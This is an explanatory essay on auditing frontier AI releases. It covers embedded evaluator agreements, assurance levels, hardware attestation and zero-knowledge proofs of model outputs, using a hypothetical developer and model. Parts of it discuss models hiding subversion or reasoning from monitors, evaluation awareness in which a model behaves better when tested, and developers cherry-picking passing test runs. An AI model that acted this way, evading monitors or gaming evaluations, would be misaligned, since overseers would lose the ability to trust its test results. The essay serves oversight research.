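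The test log needs a closer look because a model with a true success rate of 25% on the hacking test would still come in under Marlow's 20% limit and pass about one time in eight. If the testers ran the whole test five times and attached only the lowest score, the model's chance of passing would rise to nearly half. So Nadia asks for a list of every run and compares it with the computing team's record of how much processor time the testers used. This check relies on the two teams keeping separate records.

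Meeting minutes and dates show what the reviewers knew when they signed. Ines approved the release on 20 March, so if the testers revised their biology report on 24 March, she relied on an older version.

For the rest, Nadia has to talk to people. Only Ines can say whether she read the results and felt free to refuse. Tomas declined to sign because he wanted longer tests. He is probably the most useful witness, since he can point to the weakest evidence in the file. If Nadia interviewed only the people who signed, she might miss his objection.

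The GovAI paper sets out six choices in designing a review: who conducts it, what sources they can use, how they assess compliance, what outsiders learn, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when the review takes place. For each choice, it suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. At a minimum, Marlow could have a consultancy read its approval documents once a year and report to management. A more thorough option would be to let a specialist team interview staff and repeat some tests before each major promotion, then publish the conclusions. A review before promotion can still change the decision, but it is under the same time pressure as the tests.

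A yearly review will often rely on samples. Suppose Marlow made 200 promotions last year and ten lacked proper approval. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of those ten about 81% of the time. If only one promotion lacked proper approval, the sample would include it 15% of the time. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect repeated failures than a single exception, which can still matter a great deal, as Microsoft's early trial of GPT-4 in India showed. Few models reach public service, so an auditor can reasonably check every promotion to that stage, but she still depends on the company for a complete list of promotions.

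### The four assurance levels

The table shows what an auditor sees and can conclude at each of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026.

| Level | Access and method | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
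| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across systems and company processes | More confidence, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | No materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

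Only AAL-4 is meant for cases where the developer deceives its auditor. At AAL-2, Nadia could read all the minutes Marlow gave her and interview everyone Marlow introduced. But however many such documents she received, she would still have to assume that there were no other minutes and no one else worth interviewing.

Nadia would do better with a record that is hard to fit to a false story. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, along with model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Training or serving a large model takes a lot of processor time, so if Marlow can account for all of its processors, it has little capacity left for an undeclared model. Nadia would then have to trust the list of processors, but that assumes less than trusting everything Marlow tells her.

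Under the proposal, auditors must also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding lapses when those conditions change. A finding about Heron-7's safeguards might lapse as soon as any digest in its release record changes, while a finding about how Marlow's reviewers work could remain valid for months.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

External evaluators often used to receive only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and nobody can examine those by querying the model.

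On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what assessors receive depends on the assessment and may include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with researchers and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three claims depend partly on the last, because finding no sign of subversion is weak evidence if models can hide it.

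METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these details from OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

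Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can also read the models' raw written reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and documents from safety cases. They can request more, and will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment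 in early 2027.

As announced, these assignments cover how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice bad behaviour. None is a compliance review, so an assessor could do the work well without learning who approved a release or who objected.

The rules on talking to staff would also make a compliance review difficult. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If Marlow had the same rule, Tomas could not quietly tell Nadia why he had refused to sign unless Marlow had already approved him. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed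 to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

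These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. In 2025, the company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI developers, that evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

### The September promise and Anthropic's terms

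In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations have signed it.

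Anthropic came closer in October, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. The OpenAI column below also draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which explains when OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo.

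| | The Forum's minimum | OpenAI with Apollo and Transluce | Anthropic with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Agreed models and records | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams |
| What the developer may withhold | Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property (Apollo) | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
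| Talking to staff | Candid and one-on-one | Employees approved in advance; others after involving OpenAI (Apollo) | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Redactions | Time-limited, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Confidential information (Apollo); intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce) | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can publicly question |
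| Payment | Never dependent on the findings | None (Transluce) | None; METR uses its own funding |

The difference is clearest in METR's access. At Anthropic, METR has roughly the access of a risk assessment team, while at the other company it is starting with a single training run. But METR is so far the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three levels and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

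Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also points out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and can use a set process to get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Anthropic agrees in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards. A cautious start is reasonable when outsiders will see unreleased models, but the Forum's letter was two months old by then, and the lack of a formal standard did not prevent Anthropic from giving METR much wider access.

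Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His dismissal may colour his view, but he was also OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but agrees that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its White House Accord commitments and did not mention the pledge.

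### Independence and confidentiality

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen people before they see its unreleased models, but the power to choose assessors also lets a developer favour those it expects to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

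Payment creates a similar problem. Transluce is accepting no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Even so, The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

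Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models, but says the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. By that standard, Accenture doesn't look independent of Anthropic.

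Firms that sell evaluation also have an interest in promoting it. When Accenture announced the partnership, its chief executive, Julie Sweet, called embedded evaluators "an important part of the safety landscape". Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Nonprofits have the same interest to a lesser degree. Apollo called embedded evaluators necessary seven weeks before it announced its pilot with OpenAI, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce. Their point about finished models is still sound, but evaluators' arguments about how much evaluation the industry needs to buy deserve more scepticism.

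Nobody yet accredits these assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Assessors' main commercial risk today comes from being too strict, and the threat of losing accreditation would give them a reason not to be too lenient.

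The case for confidentiality is also strong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this information privately and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks, a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters. Anthropic, for example, doesn't share its model architecture with METR. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would miss more. An assessor who couldn't see the design would have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

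Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly, in which case the auditor has to trust the summary.

If a developer withholds something, the assessor should be free to tell readers so, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Otherwise, the public could assume that the assessor had checked something and found no problem, when the assessor had not been allowed to check it. The Forum also wants redactions to be time-limited. This matters for a release gate because a finding that the public cannot read until after the launch is of little use in deciding whether to launch.

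### Can an assessor delay a release?

Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings, but none of the announced terms gives METR or any other assessor a vote or veto over model releases.

Transluce can reach people who may have the power to halt a release. It can take disputes about access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, including anything about internal models that the public can't see. If the committee can halt a release, an assessor's warning could lead it to do so. The committee would still make the decision, and Transluce has not described any finding that would oblige the committee to act.

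GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends clear escalation mechanisms, continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports would be a large improvement on a six-week pilot, but developers can release models much more often than that. Google, for example, released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after its disputed Deep Think update. To affect a launch, an escalation route has to produce an answer within days.

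Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions. Apollo wants assessors to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This would suit a release gate, because a safety case usually depends on a few such claims. If Marlow's safety case for Heron-7 relies on its monitors detecting attempts to contact outside machines, and Nadia shows that the monitors often miss these attempts, the safety case fails. The gate could then treat the reviewers' approvals as void until Marlow fixes the monitors or writes a new argument.

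A full veto would be simpler and would give the assessor real power over the developer's leaders. But it would make her partly responsible for every release she allowed, so she would later be auditing her own decisions. Developers would have even more reason to choose lenient assessors. A small nonprofit that blocked a valuable model could face a lawsuit it couldn't afford. In its letter, the Forum already asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits for assessors who only report their findings, and for funding that would continue even if they reached an unflattering conclusion.

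A temporary hold seems a better compromise. If Nadia found that a safety claim was false, she could delay Heron-7 for ten working days while Marlow's board read her evidence and answered in writing. The board could still release the model, but it could not later claim ignorance. A two-week delay would cost a developer of Anthropic's size about $50 million, based on the revenue figures used earlier. A developer could afford to agree to that, but the contract should limit how often an assessor can use the power.

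Brundage and colleagues would also put outside pressure on developers by having governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. A developer could still ignore a bad report, but it might lose those governments as customers.

Marlow could enforce a ten-day hold by adding a condition to its policy check that blocked a model from loading while an assessor's signed objection was open. But Marlow's administrators could delete that condition as easily as they had added it. Nadia would need a contract or a law that forbade them to delete it, and a way to see whether the check was still running on Marlow's servers after she left.

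## How can an outsider know which model was tested and what the result was?

An embedded assessor can read a developer's test records, but most people who depend on the results never will. Suppose Sofia works for a regulator in another country, and Marlow tells her that Heron-7 succeeded in 12 of 80 trials of a hacking test. She has no access to Marlow's offices, staff or model weights. Before she relies on the score, she needs to know that the testers used the file with digest 9f3a, that they ran the test she has in mind, and that nobody changed the result afterwards.

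If Marlow's testers signed the score, Sofia would have to rely on their honesty. She could instead ask for a statement signed by the processor that ran the test, or for a mathematical proof that the computation was correct. Marlow can provide either without revealing the weights.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor. Software outside the TEE, including the machine's operating system, cannot read or change what runs inside it, and the processor can report which code it loaded there. Remote attestation is the procedure for checking such a report from a distance. Marlow's hacking test would go like this:

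1. Sofia sends Marlow a nonce, a random number that she has never used before.
2. The processor loads the test program into the TEE and computes a digest of the code. This digest is the measurement, and here it begins with d27e.
3. The test program loads Heron-7's weights, computes their digest, 9f3a, and runs the 80 trials.
4. The processor signs a report with a key that never leaves the hardware. The report contains the measurement and a digest of the nonce, the weights' digest and the score.
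5. Sofia checks the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for her to make. The signature must be valid under the chip manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match the value she expects, and the nonce must be the one she sent, so that Marlow cannot reuse an old report. If all three pass, she has evidence that a genuine TEE loaded the expected program. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE's design, whether her list of expected values is up to date, and how well the manufacturer protects its signing system.

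The processor measures only the code that the TEE starts with, not the weights, which arrive later. Sofia's trust in the digest 9f3a therefore depends on her trust in the program that computed it, so she has to know what that program does.

### Secret programs

If Marlow publishes the test program's source code, Sofia can read it, build the program and compute the measurement herself. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces the same bytes. If Marlow publishes only the finished program, Sofia can still compute its measurement, but the program will be harder to read.

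However, much of the software around a model is secret. Suppose Marlow's safety case relies on a private program that screens requests about biological weapons. Marlow tells Sofia to expect a measurement beginning with 88f4, and the server reports a matching one. She knows that the server is running the program Marlow named, but not whether that program screens anything. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that a verifier in her position can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". For everything else, she has to trust the developer, who supplied the expected value.

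### Joining a build certificate to an audit certificate

Imamura, of the Japanese company Acompany, designed a procedure that doesn't require this trust in the developer. It assumes a malicious developer who may present forged, outdated or mismatched certificates and code. The verifier still trusts the processor and its manufacturer's certificates, but not the operating system or any other software outside a TEE. The developer expects the verifier to follow the procedure but also to try to learn the secret code.

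The procedure uses two programs, both running in TEEs. The builder, an idea from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues, turns source code into a finished program. The auditor examines the source code with automatic tools, for example by looking for security flaws or checking a mathematical proof. Marlow feeds its secret code to both. The builder and auditor themselves must be open to public inspection so that Sofia can work out their measurements without asking Marlow.

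Each program issues a certificate, which is an attestation report with the relevant digests attached. Suppose the source code of Marlow's screening program has a digest beginning with 5b22, and the settings for building it have a digest beginning with e0a1. Sofia receives:

```
build certificate:  source 5b22, settings e0a1  ->  program 88f4
audit certificate:  source 5b22, settings e0a1  ->  "no request can skip the screen"
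running server:     program 88f4
```

Both certificates contain the source digest 5b22, so they concern the same code. The build certificate links that code to program 88f4, and the server reports that it is running 88f4. Sofia can conclude that the running program came from source code that passed the audit, although she has seen neither.

The comparisons reject several kinds of substitution:

| What the developer presents | Why Sofia rejects it |
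|---|---|
| An audit certificate for different source code | The source digests differ |
| An audit certificate for the same source code with other build settings | The settings digests differ |
| A server running some other program | The server's measurement is not 88f4 |
| A certificate from an altered builder or auditor | The measurement differs from that of the public version |
| A certificate with an edited verdict | The verdict no longer matches the digest in the signed report |

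Imamura also says the comparison rejects a swapped auxiliary input, such as a private proof about the code. But the build certificate, as the paper defines it, contains no digest of that input to compare. The omission seems minor, because the audit certificate still records a digest of the input the auditor used.

This kind of certificate can be reused for every server that runs the program. Unlike the server's own report, it does not need a nonce, because it records a finished computation. If the manufacturer later stops trusting a version of the chip's internal software because of a security flaw, certificates issued under that version become invalid and Marlow has to repeat the work.

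Sofia also relies on the tools inside the builder and auditor. A sabotaged compiler could turn harmless source code into a harmful program, which is one reason to make the builder public. A program may also load code from other files on the server while it runs. Those files can change without changing the program's measurement, so the server has to attest to them separately.

Imamura built only part of this system. The prototype checks the syntax of a short Python program and scans it for security flaws with an existing tool called Bandit. It runs in Intel's SGX, a type of TEE, on a rented Microsoft cloud machine and produces a valid audit certificate. It does not include the builder, and it does not test an AI model.

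The paper also sketches a version for language models, which is closer to what Sofia needs. An audit program would run a benchmark, such as a test of resistance to malicious instructions, and certify the score together with the digest of the weights. A server with public code would later compute the digest of the weights it loaded, and Sofia could compare that digest with the certified one. This version needs no builder, because the audit applies to the weights as they are.

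### Safety benchmarks inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran benchmarks on a small language model. Their paper, *Attestable Audits* (2025), describes a test in which the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them.

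The developer and the auditor first check the TEE's attestation, which includes a fresh encryption key. The developer encrypts the model's weights with that key, the auditor encrypts the test code and questions with it, and both send their files to the TEE, which alone can decrypt them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test code and the model from interfering with the rest of the system. It then publishes the overall result in a public log, with a signed statement that contains the digests of the model, the test code and the questions.

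The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product, to run a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits each. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversation. For comparison, they also ran the model at higher precision on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

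| | TEE, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. By these prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that matches the price of an ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and the TEE itself only about doubles the price.

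The TEE's slowness matters more than its price. Suppose Heron-7 were as small as this Llama model and each of its 80 hacking trials used 50,000 tokens. The test would take about five and a half hours on the GPU and 25 days in the TEE, but the TEE would cost only $232. Marlow could rent 25 machines and finish in about a day for the same total price.

Model size is a harder problem. Some newer GPUs have their own TEEs, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system using them could reduce the overhead to about five times. But they wrote in 2025 that these TEEs did not yet work across several GPUs, and Heron-7's terabyte of weights would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

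The design lets a developer test a quantized copy of a large model and serve the full version. A TEE makes the copy and signs a statement linking the two digests, so outsiders can treat the copy's test results as an approximation of the full model's. However, the quantized Llama answered fewer knowledge questions correctly, partly because of its lower precision. If a dangerous ability declined in the same way, the test would understate that ability in the full model, which is another reason to test the exact file that Marlow plans to serve.

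### Who should hold the machine

A TEE's guarantees weaken when the party that outsiders distrust has physical possession of the machine. Imamura therefore recommends that the builder and the auditor be hosted by a neutral third party, which has no reason to forge certificates for the developer or steal the developer's secrets. Cloud companies are natural candidates because they tightly control access to their data centres and often do not disclose where the machines are.

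However, a cloud company is not always neutral. Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, would have been a poor host for a test of GPT-4 in 2022 because it was trying out an early version in its own search engine. In the Cambridge prototype, AWS both supplies the TEE technology and hosts the machine, so an outsider who doubts AWS has nobody else to rely on. If Sofia distrusts Marlow's government, she cannot rely on any host that the government can command.

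Her own agency could host the machine, but then Marlow would have to trust the agency with its weights. Both sides might accept a site in a third country, with staff from each present whenever anyone opened the cabinet.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result more likely to be noticed. But a flaw in any one of the TEEs could then expose the weights and questions.

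### Proving a result without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Sofia could check one on an ordinary computer. She would have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not a chip manufacturer or a host.

South, Camuto and colleagues applied this idea to benchmarks in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. They first convert the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that any correct run must satisfy. The developer then runs the benchmark as usual and saves the inputs and outputs. For each output, the developer produces a proof that a model with a particular weights digest gives that output for that input.

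If the developer publishes all the proofs together, anyone can calculate the score but can also see every answer. If the answers are sensitive, the developer can instead produce a further proof that reveals only the score. Later, a user who doubts which model produced a reply can challenge the developer to prove that the reply came from a model with the same digest as the one tested.

In 2024, producing such proofs was far too slow for a serious language model. For the largest language model that South and colleagues tested, which had 250,000 parameters, a proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file of preparatory data. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so proving a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours unless several computers shared the work.

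The computation these proofs require has since fallen a great deal. In April 2026, Bicakci still described them as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it had tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on a single GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. The developer must first spend about 39 minutes preparing a commitment, which works like a digest of the weights and covers roughly 16 million requests.

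Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model.

A multiple-choice biology test would suit FlashProve well. If Marlow put 1,000 short questions to Heron-7 and proved each single-token answer, a system of this speed would finish in under three hours. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and Sofia could check them in six hours on one processor thread. However, the checking program requires the questions and answers, so she would have to see both, which is a drawback if the questions contain dangerous information.

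The hacking test in the earlier example would not fit in FlashProve, which handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, because each trial used 50,000. Sable, a system announced in November 2026, can handle longer texts. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds. The system proves every token of a reply and that the model stopped where its rules required. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, although an optional setting checks a whole reply against a looser standard.

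Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's internal values, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. For now the system suits models whose weights are already public, so a developer like Marlow could not safely use it for large numbers of tests.

Both systems also prove the output of a slightly different model from the one most companies serve. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and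 none matched at every position.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's preferred token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match the ordinary model's throughout less than once in a thousand times. Benchmark scores can be much more stable than token choices. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and arithmetic tests. A small shift can still decide whether a model passes a strict limit, so Marlow should test and serve the same version.

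| | What the prototype ran | Measured cost | Does it keep the weights secret? | What must an outsider trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imamura | A code analyser on a Python program | Not reported | Designed to, but not tried on a model | Chip manufacturer, host, public audit program |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Three benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter model | About 48 times the price of a GPU | Yes | AWS and the audit program |
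| South and colleagues | Small models, the largest language model having 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token for that model | Yes | Cryptography and the checking software |
| FlashProve | A 400-billion-parameter model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Yes | Cryptography and the checking software |
| Solberg | Models of 30 to 33 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the computing time | No | Cryptography and the checking software |

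The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, to show that the protocol is sound. The team also wrote a slow checking program in Lean as a reference. The fast checking program that most people would use has no such guarantee, although the two programs agreed on every proof in the team's tests. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

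According to Imamura, zero-knowledge proofs are still impractical for other parts of an audit, such as building software or running long automatic searches for bugs, because more complex computations take more work to prove. A TEE can run existing tools almost unchanged, so Marlow could use one to audit its screening program and use zero-knowledge proofs for short tests of the model.

### Choosing which results to show

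Marlow could run a test many times, receive a valid certificate each time, and show Sofia only the best one. Imamura acknowledges this limit, known as selective disclosure. A certificate establishes the result of one test, but not that other tests gave similar results.

A model that should fail, but has about a one-in-eight chance of passing a single 80-trial test, would have about a 93% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs. The certificate for a passing run would be genuine, but it would not show that the other 19 runs took place.

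As the relying party, Sofia can prevent much of this by specifying in advance the test program, the questions, the number of trials, the model's settings and the limit, and accepting no certificate for anything else. If Marlow does not produce the certificate by an agreed date, Sofia should treat Heron-7 as having failed, because Marlow could otherwise withhold a bad result.

Announcing the test, however, could let Marlow train Heron-7 on the questions. Sofia can avoid this by publishing only a digest of them. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor encrypts the questions for one particular TEE, using a key that the TEE has just created. If Sofia does this once and the public test program allows only one run, Marlow gets only one attempt. Other relying parties would then have to trust Sofia's choice of questions, at least until she published them.

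A certificate's digest of the weights also shows which version of the model was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as technically tractable with current methods. It describes such proof as useful to auditors because modifying a model can invalidate earlier results.

### Weak tests

A certificate can be valid even if the test was bad. South and colleagues write that their attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Bicakci likewise writes that, for AI systems that score grant applications, attestation certifies the process but not the quality of the judgement.

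Suppose Marlow's hacking test gives Heron-7 one attempt at each task and no tools, and the certificate accurately reports that the model succeeded in 12 of 80 trials. A skilled attacker might give the same model hacking tools and let it try each task a hundred times. Sofia can judge how far the score underestimates the danger only if she can read the test program and has the expertise to assess it. She may need to hire a specialist before she prescribes the test.

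Attestation also works best for tests that fit inside a sealed machine and that a program can score, such as knowledge questions. Tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) are harder to fit, especially if the agents work across a network of machines. The OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents, far more than any of these prototypes could run. If regulators accepted only certified results, developers might concentrate on the tests that are easiest to certify instead of those that matter most.

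South and colleagues suggest that a certificate could eventually cover red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The certificate could prove that the model gave certain replies to certain prompts, but a person would still have to judge whether the red team had tried hard enough.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, judged from the model's written reasoning, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

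This alone does not show that the model behaved differently when it recognized a test. But if a model does behave better when tested, the certificate will accurately report a score that is too reassuring. Better hardware or cryptography cannot correct this, because the computation happened as the certificate describes. Keeping the questions secret does not solve the problem either, since a model may recognize a test from its style or from an artificial setting.

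Sofia could also ask that the test program count the trials in which Heron-7's written reasoning mentions a test and include that number in the certificate. At a rate of 20.6%, about 16 of the 80 trials would contain such a remark. If Heron-7 held back in all 16 and failed them, its 12 successes came from the other 64 trials, a success rate of 19% instead of 15%. The upper end of the 95% interval would rise from 24% to 30%, well above Marlow's 20% limit.

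The true figure could be higher still, because a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. Sofia would need other evidence to detect that, such as a comparison of Heron-7's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

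## How can an outsider know that only approved models are running?

Sofia now has certified results for the Heron-7 file with digest 9f3a. She doesn't yet know whether Marlow's customers get their answers from that file, or whether Marlow is also running an unapproved model. She can check the first with evidence about one service, but to rule out an unapproved model she needs an account of every computer that could run one.

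### Attested serving and public version logs

Marlow's server can attest to the model it holds the same way the test machine does, by running the serving program in a TEE. The signed report should cover every part listed in the release record, plus an encryption key the program has just created. A customer's software checks the report and encrypts its requests with that key, so only the attested program can read them.

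The customer's software also needs a list of approved digests. Marlow could enter every approved version in a tamper-evident log that anyone can read, rather than send each customer a separate list, because it could send different lists to different customers. Each entry would contain the release record's digest and the signatures of Ines, Priya and Lena. The customer's software would refuse any server whose digests did not match an entry.

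Customers can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator combines the digests of neighbouring entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest, called the root, covers everything. In a log of a million entries, the operator can show that one entry is included by sending about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The customer's software combines these with the entry and checks that the result equals the root. This works only if everyone sees the same log, so Sofia and other outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

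Google could have settled the dispute over its Deep Think update by attesting its servers and publicly logging the model digests. Anyone could then have checked whether the update used the same weights as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

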